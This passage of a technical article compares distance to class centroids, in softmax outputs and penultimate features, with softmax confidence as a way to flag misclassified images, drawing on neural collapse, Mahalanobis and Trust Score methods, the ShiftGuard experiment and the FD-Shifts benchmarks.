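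The check would flag many correct predictions. About 4,100 correct training predictions, or 7%, lie at or beyond 0.05, compared with the 28 in the published overlap. At 0.01, the check would flag more than half of the correct predictions in seven of the ten classes, because the median distance of correct predictions exceeds 0.01 for every digit except zero, one and six. Eights would be affected most, since even an eight classified with complete certainty lies about 0.036 from its class centroid.

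These thresholds would also depend heavily on a few extreme errors, so a different set of training errors could change them considerably. A workable threshold has to allow some errors.

The 2024 paper also examines lower thresholds, down to a tenth of the original values. At that level, Sikar and colleagues would still accept 84% of the eights as correct and leave 16% to human judgement. This is bound to look safe by true-class distance, because no error can come anywhere near 0.07. But the 87 errors within 0.05 by predicted-class distance would pass almost any threshold of that size. The plot shows how many correct predictions a lower threshold excludes, but it cannot show how many errors remain.

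### The companion matrix

Sikar and colleagues use the distances in the opposite way in their 2024 paper on the Misclassification Likelihood Matrix, a table of how readily a network confuses each pair of digits. For each pair, they search all the test images of one digit for the one closest to the other digit's centroid. They take the reciprocal of that distance and scale each row to sum to one, so that a small distance becomes a high likelihood of confusion. A four that lies 0.014 from the centroid of the nines has a reciprocal distance of about 71, compared with about 1.4 for a four halfway between the two centroids.

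In the matrix, closeness to another class's centroid thus counts as a sign of error. In deployment, that other class is the predicted class, and the flagging method treats closeness to its centroid as a reason to trust the prediction. Both uses can make sense, because the matrix starts from labelled images and describes pairs of classes. But the companion paper also cites the earlier result as demonstrating that misclassified examples lie farther from "centroids", without saying which ones. A reader could easily take this as support for the check in deployment.

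### Errors still lie farther out on average

The 2024 table contains some evidence about predicted-class distances. By the triangle inequality, an output's distances to the true and predicted centroids must add up to at least the distance between those two centroids. The closest pair of MNIST centroids is 1.368 apart, and misclassified training images lie 1.042 from their true centroids on average. They must therefore lie at least 0.326 from their predicted centroids on average, more than ten times the 0.031 average for correct predictions.

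The average softmax outputs are consistent with this. In the first version of the 2025 paper, Sikar and colleagues group the errors by predicted digit. Among pictures wrongly called zero, for example, zero still has the highest average probability, but it leads by only about one order of magnitude, compared with over two for correct predictions. They interpret the more even spread among errors as a sign of the network's uncertainty. Part of that evenness could come from averaging pictures of different digits, each of which the network confused with just one other, but this averaging cannot explain the lower average probability of the predicted digit.

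Another finding from 2024 also holds for distance to the predicted class's centroid, although it concerns whole classes. Lines fitted to each MNIST digit's accuracy against its mean distance had slopes of −0.806 for the training set and −0.677 for the test set. Both slopes can be reproduced from the published table using only the correctly classified images, whose true and predicted classes are the same, so the choice of centroid makes no difference. On the training line, a digit with a mean distance 0.01 higher has an accuracy about 0.8 percentage points lower. Much of this slope comes from the eights, which have both the largest mean distance and the most errors. Without them, the training slope falls to about −0.54.

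An image's distance from the centroid of its predicted class clearly helps indicate whether the prediction is wrong, even though no threshold separates correct from incorrect predictions. About 8% of the MNIST training images lie at least 0.05 from that centroid, and they include 839 of the 926 errors. The classifier is wrong on 17% of these images, compared with 0.16% of the images closer than 0.05.

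## Centroids in the penultimate features

Distance between softmax outputs closely tracks softmax confidence because the softmax output keeps only a small part of what the network computed. The MNIST network of Sikar and colleagues computes 128 penultimate features for each picture, but its softmax output depends only on the nine independent differences between the ten class scores, each of which is a weighted sum of the features. The features can therefore vary in at least 119 independent directions without changing the prediction or the confidence. Two pictures with identical softmax outputs can have very different features, and they can be distinguished only by a distance between feature vectors.

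Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured distance in feature space because softmax confidence can be high for an abnormal image that lies far from the boundary between classes. This argument is weaker for ordinary misclassifications. Feature directions that don't affect which class the network picks help to find errors only if images with unusual features are also harder to classify.

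### Why features gather around class means

A centroid is a useful reference point only if the features of its class form a compact group. Training tends to produce such groups. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three standard types of network on seven datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and continued long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. They named the resulting pattern neural collapse. Let h be the feature vector of a training image, μ_c the mean of class c, μ_G the mean of all features and C the number of classes. As training continues, four things happen:

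- The features of each class shrink towards the class mean. The within-class covariance Σ_W, which is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ, goes to zero. Papers call this NC1.
- Measured from μ_G, the class means become equally long and spread out evenly. The cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), which for ten classes means an angle of about 96 degrees.
- The last layer's weight vector for each class aligns with μ_c − μ_G.
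- The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest to h.

A plausible explanation is that training keeps increasing the lead of the correct class's score, just as it moves softmax centroids towards their corners. Scaling up the weights would increase this lead, but weight decay penalises large weights. The lead can grow with a smaller penalty if the features of all images in a class point in one direction and the directions of different classes are far apart.

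Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, found in more than 3,900 training runs that weight decay is essential for collapse in practice, and that the result depends on how the decay is applied. The optimisers SGD and Adam produced collapse, but AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding the penalty to the gradient, did not. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, their measure of within-class spread ended at 0.05 for SGD, 0.04 for Adam and 0.20 for AdamW. AdamW still reduced the spread by 97% from its initial value, so the features gathered around their class means. AdamW fell further short of collapse on the even spacing of the means and their alignment with the weights.

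Full neural collapse takes prolonged training, although *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the same tendencies appear earlier. The MNIST network of Sikar and colleagues probably reached only partial collapse. It classified 98.46% of its training images correctly, while Papyan and colleagues put the start of the final phase of training at 99.9%.

Collapse also ties feature distance to softmax confidence. Suppose the class means are equally long, the weight vector of class k is α(μ_k − μ_G) for some constant α, and the biases favour no class. If d_k is the distance from h to μ_k, expanding the squares shows that each class score equals −αd_k²/2 plus a term that is the same for every class. The softmax output is then

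pₖ = exp(−αdₖ²/2) / Σⱼ exp(−αdⱼ²/2)

In such a network, softmax confidence already compares the distance to the predicted class's centroid with the distances to all the others. This also holds for new images, because it depends only on the weights and the centroids. Confidence does not reflect how large the distances are overall, since adding the same amount to every squared distance does not change pₖ. The distance to the predicted class's centroid does reflect this, but being far from every centroid is a clearer sign that an image is unfamiliar than that it is misclassified.

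### Less collapse on new images

Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, whereas a deployed check receives new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured it on both. They divided the spread within classes by the spread between them:

average of ‖h − μ_y‖² / average of ‖μ_c − μ_G‖²

Here y is the image's correct class, and a ratio near zero means tight, well-separated groups. Several networks were trained on five datasets until the training loss was below 10⁻⁵. On training images the ratio usually came close to zero, although some networks still had a noticeable spread on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. On test images it stayed well above zero in every case, even when the class means were computed from the test images.

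Misclassified test images account for some of this spread, because their features lie among those of another class. To allow for this, Hui and colleagues ran K-means on the test features of a CIFAR-10 network and measured each image's distance to the nearest cluster centre, regardless of class. The ratio fell but did not approach zero. As they increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the spread of the test features decreased and that of the training features increased.

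The check needs some of this spread around the class means, because if every new image landed exactly on a class mean, all predicted-class distances would be zero and could not be used to rank predictions. Distances measured on training images do not reliably predict distances on new ones, and a threshold taken from them will tend to flag too many correct predictions.

Collapse also weakens on harder tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that Papyan and colleagues measured a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of around 10⁻⁴ for MNIST but above 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet. A small ratio also doesn't prove that a class has lost its internal structure. In *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026), the usual NC1 measure fell by two to three orders of magnitude on training images, while a topological measure of within-class variability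 rose from 0.01–0.11 to 0.26–0.72.

*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that for well-separated classes a particular training procedure gives approximate collapse and a small test error. This is compatible with the findings of Hui and colleagues, because new images can fall on the right side of the boundary without landing on the class mean.

### Distance to one centroid

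To compare the possible distances, suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, with centroids at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Within each class, each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the network predicts the class with the nearer centroid. Point A at (0.1, 0) lies 1.9 from the centroid of its predicted class and 2.1 from the other. For point B at (2, 3), these distances are 3 and 5.

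By Bayes' rule, the log-odds in favour of the predicted class are half the difference between the squared distances, which is (4.41 − 3.61)/2 = 0.4 for A and (25 − 9)/2 = 8 for B. The prediction therefore has a 40% chance of being wrong for A and about a 0.03% chance for B. A is much more likely to be misclassified, unless B belongs to neither class.

Euclidean distance, ‖h − c_ŷ‖, is 1.9 for A and 3 for B, so it flags B first. It weights every feature equally and assumes that each class spreads equally in all directions. If one feature has values in the hundreds and the rest lie between 0 and 1, that feature almost entirely determines the distance.

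Standardising prevents this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation σᵢ. *ShiftGuard* uses the version

d = √( (1/D) Σᵢ ((hᵢ − c_ŷ,ᵢ)/σᵢ)² )

where D is the number of features, 512 in that network. It sets σᵢ to at least 0.001 so that a nearly constant feature cannot dominate. The formula ignores correlations, so if two features always rise and fall together it counts the same deviation twice.

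*ShiftGuard* computes σᵢ from correct examples of all classes together, so σᵢ includes the differences between classes. In the example, the horizontal feature then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, while the vertical one stays at 1. Without the factor 1/D, A's distance shrinks to 0.85 and B's remains 3. Standardising this way gives less weight to the feature that distinguishes the classes, which may have weakened the distance score in *ShiftGuard*'s comparison with softmax confidence. Subtracting the class mean from each example before computing σᵢ would avoid this problem.

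Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account as well:

d² = (h − c_ŷ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − c_ŷ)

Lee and colleagues use a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, estimated from the deviations of training features from their class means. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Deviations of (1, 1) and (1, −1) from the centroid have the same Euclidean length, 1.41, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second is larger because the features deviate in opposite directions, which is rare when they are so strongly correlated.

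Mahalanobis distance is the natural choice if the features of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that such a model produces class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are not normally distributed, so using one does not imply that the assumption holds. They tested the model by assigning test images to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, and got about the same accuracy as the softmax classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This suggests that the normal model puts the boundaries between classes in roughly the right places, but whether an image is flagged also depends on how features are distributed far from the mean.

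Lee and colleagues score an image by its distance to the closest class, which need not be the predicted one. Distance to the predicted class is better for finding misclassifications. If another class is closer, the network's prediction differs from the class of the nearest centroid, and using the smallest distance hides that warning.

The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. With 512 features it has 131,328 distinct entries, and it cannot be inverted if there are fewer reference images than features. The inverse gives the most weight to the directions in which the features vary least. If Σ is estimated from training images, neural collapse may have made some of the variances in these directions much smaller than they are for new images.

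In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested both assumptions on networks trained on ImageNet. If features were normally distributed, feature vectors of the same class would have similar lengths. In one network, SwinV2-B, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. Longer vectors also had larger distances, whether or not the image belonged to a known class.

To fix this, they replace h with h/‖h‖ before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. With this change, a measure of how far the class variances depart from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 in SwinV2-B and stayed at 0.05 in a Vision Transformer whose features already fitted the assumptions. Across 44 ImageNet models, the change improved the detection of unfamiliar images. It is less clear whether it also helps detect ordinary errors, because doubling h doubles the gaps between the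 class scores, apart from the biases, and so the discarded length affects softmax confidence.

None of these refinements changes the order in the example when spread is measured within classes. That spread is 1 in every direction, so within-class standardisation and Mahalanobis distance both leave A at 1.9 and B at 3 (up to the factor 1/D). A score must take the other class into account to flag A first.

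### Comparing the predicted class with its nearest rival

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed such a score, the Trust Score:

distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

A low score suggests a misclassification, and a score below 1 means that another class is nearer than the predicted one. With distances measured to centroids, the score is 2.1/1.9 ≈ 1.11 for A and 5/3 ≈ 1.67 for B, so it flags A first, which agrees with the probabilities.

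However, the ratio also approaches 1 for any point far from all classes, whether or not its class is ambiguous. A point at (2, 30) lies 30 from its own centroid and 30.27 from the other, so its ratio is 1.01. The score would flag this point before A, although under the assumed model its prediction is as safe as B's. Flagging distant points is an advantage if the check should also catch unfamiliar inputs.

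Jiang and colleagues mention centroids only as an alternative. Their standard version represents each class by a set of training examples. They discard the fraction α of examples that lie farthest from their k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 10 in their experiments. The distance to a class is then the distance to its nearest remaining example.

It has also been proven that, given enough data and under certain assumptions, a high Trust Score implies that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score implies that it disagrees. One assumption is that an image clearly nearer to the dense region of one class than to that of another is more likely to belong to the first. Even the best possible classifier gets some ambiguous images wrong, so the guarantee covers unreasonable predictions rather than all errors.

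A simpler way to use individual examples is to measure the distance from h to its k-th nearest neighbour among reference images of the predicted class. This makes no assumption about the shape of the class, but it needs enough reference images to cover that shape, and distances are larger for a class with fewer of them. Storing 512 features for each of 50,000 images takes 25.6 million numbers, compared with 5,120 for ten centroids. Like the distance to one centroid, this distance ignores the other classes, so an image on the boundary between classes can have close neighbours in its predicted class and still be misclassified.

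Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, brought in the other classes by letting neighbours vote. They find the k training images nearest to h, whatever their class, and compute

D = Σ exp(−‖h − hⱼ‖) over neighbours of the predicted class / Σ exp(−‖h − hⱼ‖) over all k neighbours

The score lies between 0 and 1 and gives the most weight to close neighbours. A low score suggests a possible misclassification. Mandelbaum and Weinshall reduced the stored training set to 5% of its size without affecting performance.

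### The results of 2017 and 2018

Mandelbaum and Weinshall tested this score on CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN, using networks with accuracies of 60%, 70.5% and 93.5%, respectively. They compared it with softmax confidence and softmax entropy, and trained each network in three ways, the first of which was ordinary cross-entropy training.

The second added a loss on pairs of images, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes those of different classes at least 25 units apart. The third, adversarial training, also trains the network on images altered slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The table gives the AUROC for telling errors from correct predictions:

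| Dataset | Training | Softmax confidence | Entropy | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pair loss | 0.834 | 0.837 | 0.853 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.843 |
| STL-10 | Ordinary | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.798 |
| STL-10 | Pair loss | 0.775 | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| STL-10 | Adversarial | 0.812 | 0.816 | 0.863 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
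| SVHN | Pair loss | 0.896 | 0.907 | 0.925 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 0.909 | 0.918 | 0.925 |

With ordinary training, the neighbour score was worse than entropy on two datasets and equal to it on the third. With special training, it was better than entropy in five of six cases, all except adversarial training on CIFAR-100. On STL-10 and SVHN, part of its advantage under the pair loss came from that loss making confidence and entropy worse.

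A fairer comparison is between the best neighbour score and the best alternative under any training method. The gain is then 0.047 on STL-10, 0.007 on SVHN and only 0.002 on CIFAR-100. The centroid check is attractive mainly because it can be added to an existing network, but these results only give a reason to consider distance when designing a new one.

Jiang and colleagues used existing networks. On five small tabular datasets, their Trust Score identified correct and incorrect predictions more precisely than the classifier's own confidence, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. On a small dataset of digits, the score's advantage shrank as they trained the network to higher accuracy.

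They then tested larger image datasets, using networks that reached 99.07% accuracy on MNIST, 95.45% on SVHN, 93.56% on CIFAR-10 and 70.48% on CIFAR-100. They measured distances between class scores, between the 128 or 512 features of the penultimate layer, and between those features after compression to 20 numbers. The choice made little difference. They concluded that for high-dimensional data the score may offer little or no improvement over confidence, and they called the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". This may be partly because, under neural collapse, softmax confidence already reflects the relative distances that the ratio measures.

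### Choosing the reference images

As with softmax centroids, the reference images should be ones that the network classified correctly. This matters even more for scores based on individual examples. A cat misclassified as a dog usually has features close to those of dogs. If it remains among the reference images for cats, the Trust Score can flag correctly classified dogs near it, because the cat class appears very close to them.

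The images should also come from outside the training set, because training pulls the features of training images towards their class means. Leaving an image out of its own centroid does not remove this effect and corrects only a smaller one. If V is the average squared distance from the true class mean and n images form the centroid, the mean squared distance to the centroid is V(1 − 1/n) for an image included in the average and V(1 + 1/n) for an equally typical new image. With 5,000 images per class, the two differ by 0.04%. Once a network fits its training set perfectly, restricting a reference set of training images to correct predictions also has no effect, since none of them are misclassified.

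A small separate set of images is enough to estimate the class centroids. *ShiftGuard* set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which the network classified 931 correctly, between 86 and 98 per class. With 90 images per class, uncertainty in the centroid increases the mean squared distance of new images by only about 1%. A full covariance matrix for 512 features would be much less reliable when estimated from the same 931 images, so it is safer to estimate only the 512 variances.

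A single centroid can fail if a class consists of several clusters, such as sevens written with and without a crossbar. If the clusters lie at (0, 3) and (0, −3), the centroid is at (0, 0), where there are no examples. A typical seven is then at distance 3 from the centroid, while an odd shape halfway between the clusters is at distance 0.

Neural collapse tends to merge such clusters. Hui and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects and trained networks to distinguish only the two groups. The more the training features had collapsed, the worse the networks later learned the original classes, which suggests that collapse had erased some of the differences within each group. But the features of new images collapse less, so their clusters may remain visible.

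One remedy is to run K-means within each class, store several centroids and use the distance to the nearest one. The number of centroids should be the one whose distances best rank errors on separate labelled images. Splitting 90 images among three clusters leaves about 30 for each, which raises the centroid estimation error from about 1% to 3%. With one centroid per reference image, the score becomes the distance to the nearest neighbour.

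## Does distance find errors better than softmax confidence?

Any network that could use a centroid check already outputs softmax confidence, so the check is worth adding only if distance ranks errors better than confidence does, or improves the ranking when combined with it. In most published comparisons on ordinary test images, confidence ranks errors better than distance.

### A fair test

Distance and softmax confidence should be compared on the same predictions from the same network, with its weights frozen. As Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, a method that changes how the network is trained also changes which images it misclassifies. If training gets worse, the additional mistakes may be easy to spot, and detecting them then raises the method's AUROC even though the method caused them. When the networks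 differ, Jaeger and colleagues recommend the AURC, which also penalises the additional errors.

The distance must be measured to the centroid of the predicted class. The centroids should be computed from labelled images outside the training set, and the test images should not be used to compute centroids, fit weights or choose thresholds.

Rounding can make softmax confidence look worse at finding errors than it is. Software usually computes softmax with 32-bit numbers. If the top class score leads the others by more than about 17, the confidence rounds to exactly 1, and all such predictions are tied. Jaeger and colleagues found rounding errors in 82% of a Vision Transformer's outputs on CIFAR-10. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.859 at 32 bits and 0.949 at 64 bits. A Mahalanobis distance reached 0.904 in the same benchmark, so distance would have looked better than confidence at the usual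 32 bits.

### Why average distances do not answer the question

The most direct test of centroid distance is *ShiftGuard*, a preprint by the independent researcher Mitra Varun Gogulapati. Misclassified test images were farther from the predicted class's centroid on average (0.714) than correctly classified ones (0.558), but these averages do not show how much the two groups overlap.

On a separate set of images, the distances had a standard deviation of 0.138. If the distances for errors and for correct predictions both followed bell curves with that spread, a gap of 0.156 between their averages would give an AUROC of only 0.79. Distance would then rank about one in five pairs of an error and a correct prediction in the wrong order. The gap in distance is also not comparable to the gap in confidence, because the two scores have different units.

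Box plots show the overlap but don't show how many images each box contains. The network in *ShiftGuard* made 13 correct predictions for every error. When distance flags a tenth of the test images, it flags roughly 8% of the correct predictions and 35% of the errors, so the flagged images still include about three times as many correct predictions as errors.

AUROC and AURC depend only on how a score ranks the images, so they can compare scores with different units. But they may not show where in the ranking the errors occur. Counting the errors in the most trusted 50% and 90% of predictions shows whether a score fails on confident predictions or doubtful ones.

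### The ShiftGuard experiment

Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 from random initial weights. Gogulapati used 45,000 of the 50,000 official training images to train the network and 2,000 to choose the best of its 40 passes through the data. Of the remaining 3,000 images, 1,000 were used to compute the centroids, 1,000 to fit combined scores and 1,000 to set thresholds. In the final evaluation, the network misclassified 708 of the 10,000 official test images, an accuracy of 92.92%.

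Gogulapati compared the standardised distance to the predicted class's centroid with softmax confidence, softmax entropy and two combinations of the signals. The last four columns of the table give the number of errors among the most trusted 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the test images:

| Score | AUROC | AURC | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 | 43 | 98 | 283 |
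| Entropy | 0.923 | 0.0086 | 8 | 43 | 98 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 0.0185 | 48 | 157 | 269 | 461 |
| Confidence + entropy | 0.924 | 0.0086 | 8 | 43 | 99 | 282 |
| All three | 0.881 | 0.0136 | 34 | 111 | 171 | 286 |

Ranking by distance puts 17.8% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 7.7% for softmax confidence. The 5,000 images ranked most trusted by distance include six times as many errors as the 5,000 ranked most trusted by confidence. A person who can check 1,000 images would see 425 of the 708 errors if the images were flagged by confidence, and 247 if they were flagged by distance.

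The AURC shows a similar gap. With 708 errors in 10,000 predictions, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.0026. The AURC for confidence is 0.0060 above that minimum, and the AURC for distance is 0.0159 above it.

To see how much the result depends on the choice of test images, Gogulapati drew 10,000 images from the test set with replacement, recomputed every AUROC, and repeated this 2,000 times. The difference in AUROC between distance and confidence was −0.101, with a 95% interval from −0.110 to −0.091. This bootstrap analysis came after the main experiment, but it used the frozen scores and influenced no other choice.

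### Adding distance to confidence

Gogulapati tested whether adding distance to confidence and entropy improves error detection, since a score that is worse on its own can still help if it catches errors that the other score misses. The test used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an error from a weighted sum of the signals, with weights fitted on 1,000 images with 76 errors. Adding distance lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881, and the bootstrap interval for the change runs from −0.049 to −0.035.

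Adding distance did the most harm among confident predictions. At 50% coverage, it raised the number of accepted errors from 8 to 34. At 90% coverage, the counts were almost equal, with 286 errors with distance and 282 without. Distance also reduced the share of predictions that Gogulapati could accept with a guaranteed error rate.

Gogulapati offers three untested explanations. One is that distance mostly repeats the information in confidence, and the rest is noise. But repetition alone would not change the ranking, and the rank correlation between the two scores was only about 0.39, so if this explanation is right, the noise must cause most of the harm.

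Distance could be noisy because most directions in feature space don't affect which class the network chooses. With ten classes, at most nine of the 512 directions do. Suppose that the features vary independently around their class centroid with a standard deviation of 1. The other 503 directions then add about 503 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 32 across images. By comparison, an image halfway between two centroids that are 6 units apart has a squared distance only about 8 larger than a typical image's along the line between them. Real features are correlated, so the noise has fewer independent sources than in this example, but distance still includes variation unrelated to the choice of class.

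Another explanation is that logistic regression fits error probabilities rather than optimising the ranking. The average confidence on the fitting images was 0.981, so most predictions were crowded near 1, where small differences in confidence can still separate safe predictions from risky ones. Giving distance even a moderate weight can disrupt that order.

The published weights support this account. If two predictions have confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, and a single rival class has the remaining 0.01, an increase of 0.105 in distance (about three quarters of a standard deviation) cancels the difference between them in the three-signal score. For confidences of 1.000 and 0.999, an increase of 0.016 is enough. The combined score therefore ranks very confident predictions largely by distance, which fits the 34 errors at 50% coverage. The calculation shows that this formula combines the signals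 poorly, but a method that used distance only where confidence is ambiguous might not have the same problem.

The remaining explanation is that the distance was too simple. It does not account for correlations between features, and it represents each class by one point. It also does not account for the other classes, although 133 of the 708 errors were confusions between cats and dogs. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance, or the Trust Score, might have done better on the same network.

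The evidence comes from one preprint, one dataset and one training run. The bootstrap measures variation between test images, not between networks, so another run could give a different gap. Gogulapati trained with AdamW, which Zhao and colleagues found produces less neural collapse than SGD. Centroid distance might behave differently in a network whose classes form tighter groups.

### When errors lie close to a centroid

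Distance can even do worse than chance. *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives an example in which a logistic regression model classifies points in a plane from two overlapping classes, each following a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance. Confidence detected the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.445 for Mahalanobis distance, so errors tended to lie closer to a centroid than correct predictions did.

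The positions of the classes explain this. The two centroids are about 1.8 standard deviations apart, with the boundary 0.9 from each. If both classes are equally common, a misclassified point lies on average about 0.55 standard deviations past the boundary, toward the wrong centroid. Correctly classified points lie on all sides of their centroid, including far out on the side away from the boundary, where distance is large but the prediction is very safe.

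A trained image classifier usually places images in groups that are much narrower than the gaps between them. An image that the network cannot place clearly tends to fall between groups, far from every centroid. This would explain the AUROC of 0.822 in *ShiftGuard*, which is well above chance. However, an image that the network places firmly in the wrong group still has a small distance to that group's centroid.

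### The missing test of softmax centroids

*ShiftGuard* measures distance between features, so it does not directly test the original method, which averages softmax outputs. Sikar and colleagues report no comparison with a simple softmax confidence cut-off in their 2024 or 2025 paper. In their paper on the Misclassification Likelihood Matrix, they do note that distance and confidence are closely related, since the classes with the highest probabilities are those with the nearest centroids.

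Softmax-centroid distance is so close to a rescaled confidence that it could detect errors well without adding any information, so it must be compared with confidence on the same predictions. For example, an AUROC of 0.92 for distance would be no improvement if confidence reached 0.923.

The results for entropy suggest that the rest of the softmax output can add little to confidence. Entropy, like centroid distance, depends on how probability is spread across the classes other than the predicted one. On the *ShiftGuard* test images, its rank correlation with confidence rounds to 1.000. Its AUROC was only 0.0003 higher than that of confidence, and the bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero.

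Real centroids could make distance worse than confidence at finding errors, because a prediction of eight with full confidence lies farther from its centroid than some predictions of eight with a confidence of 0.97. If one of these less confident predictions is wrong and the fully confident one is correct, distance ranks the wrong one as more reliable, while confidence ranks them correctly.

This reversal hardly affects the most doubtful predictions, but it could substantially affect the AUROC or the results at 50% coverage, because so many correct predictions have a confidence close to 1. Measuring distance from the corner instead would avoid the problem but would also remove most of the difference between distance and confidence.

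In the closest published test, Granese and colleagues included the Mahalanobis distance between softmax outputs and class averages among their comparison methods. It had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence and flagged many more correct predictions. To catch 95% of the errors on CIFAR-10, it rejected 30.8% of the correct predictions, compared with 18.2% for confidence. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it rejected 85.8%, compared with 38.6% for confidence.

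These results don't show how well plain Euclidean distance finds errors. Softmax outputs always sum to one, so their covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance depends on how the software handles this. Comparing Euclidean distance with softmax confidence directly would need no new training. One could rank the stored test outputs of Sikar and colleagues' networks by each score and count the errors at each level of coverage.

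### Larger benchmarks

Softmax confidence has been the standard baseline since 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it and proposed it as a simple method that later ones should beat. On CIFAR-10, their network misclassified 4.96% of the test images, and its confidence detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.93.

One of the more promising attempts, ConfidNet (Corbière et al., 2019), trains a second network to estimate the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class. Computing this probability requires the label, as does computing the true-class distance. Without the label at test time, ConfidNet has to predict the probability from the image, and it recovers only a small part of the advantage that the label would give.

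Jaeger and colleagues included ConfidNet in FD-Shifts, a benchmark that compares scores from several research fields on the same tasks. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet's AUROC was 0.942, against 0.937 for plain confidence. On CIFAR-100 the gap was wider, 0.889 against 0.874, but ConfidNet's AURC was worse, at 0.0727 against 0.0702. The network used with ConfidNet was less accurate there, 73.3% against 75.1%, so the better ranking did not make up for the additional errors. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera photographs, ConfidNet's AURC was more than twice that of confidence.

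FD-Shifts also tests Mahalanobis distance, using the features of a Vision Transformer that had already been trained on ImageNet. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the AURC was 0.00148 for distance and 0.00095 for confidence, so distance let through about 56% more errors on average. The table sets its AUROC beside the other published results for class-mean distances on CIFAR-10:

| Test | Network | Distance | AUROC, distance | AUROC, confidence |
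|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ShiftGuard* | ResNet-18 | Standardised, features, predicted class | 0.822 | 0.923 |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Vision Transformer | Mahalanobis, features | 0.904 | 0.949 |
| Granese and colleagues | DenseNet | Mahalanobis, softmax outputs, nearest class | 0.922 | 0.938 |
| Granese and colleagues | DenseNet | Mahalanobis, class scores, nearest class | 0.844 | 0.938 |

For the last row, Granese and colleagues slightly altered each image before measuring its distance, as part of the method they were testing. The rows come from different networks, so only the two AUROC values within a row are comparable. For example, the smaller gap for the Vision Transformer could reflect a better distance measure or a better network.

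Confidence also did better than Mahalanobis distance on ordinary test images from the other five datasets in FD-Shifts. The difference in AUROC ranged from 0.038 on SVHN to 0.202 on CAMELYON, a set of microscope images of tissue. The result of *ShiftGuard* is therefore unlikely to be due only to its simple distance or its single training run.

FD-Shifts may not have compared the two scores on a single frozen network, however. For CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues list a fine-tuning learning rate of 0.01 with dropout for Mahalanobis distance, and 0.0003 without dropout for confidence. For each score, they chose the settings with the lowest AURC on separate validation images. The reported accuracy is 98.8% in both cases, but the networks may not have made the same errors.

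None of the methods in FD-Shifts beat the softmax baselines across the full range of tests. The more recent literature review in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) similarly concludes that more elaborate scores rarely detect errors better than simple ones. It also cites a benchmark of medical images under changed conditions in which no score was best throughout, so softmax confidence is a strong default but not always the best score.

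### Where distance does better

The clearest gains on ordinary images come from scores that compare several classes, such as the Trust Score. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with ten training runs of each network. They measured average precision, which is high when most flagged predictions are wrong. With a VGG16 network, the Trust Score reached 48.8% and softmax confidence 47.1%. With a Wide Residual Network, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. On CIFAR-100, with a VGG19 network, they were 72.6% and 71.8%.

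Unlike *ShiftGuard*, the Trust Score takes the nearest rival class into account and uses individual training examples instead of centroids. Qiu and Miikkulainen also applied it to the class scores instead of the penultimate features. They suggest that it did better than in earlier work because the class scores have fewer dimensions. That may be right, but Jiang and colleagues had also tried class scores and found that the choice of layer made little difference.

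The gains are also small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Both scores used the same network in each run, so a consistent difference could still be real, but Qiu and Miikkulainen report no significance test for this pair. Across 125 mostly small, non-image datasets, the Trust Score had a worse average rank than confidence, 3.9 against 2.9 among eight methods. Its rank also varied more than any other method's, from best on some datasets to worst on others.

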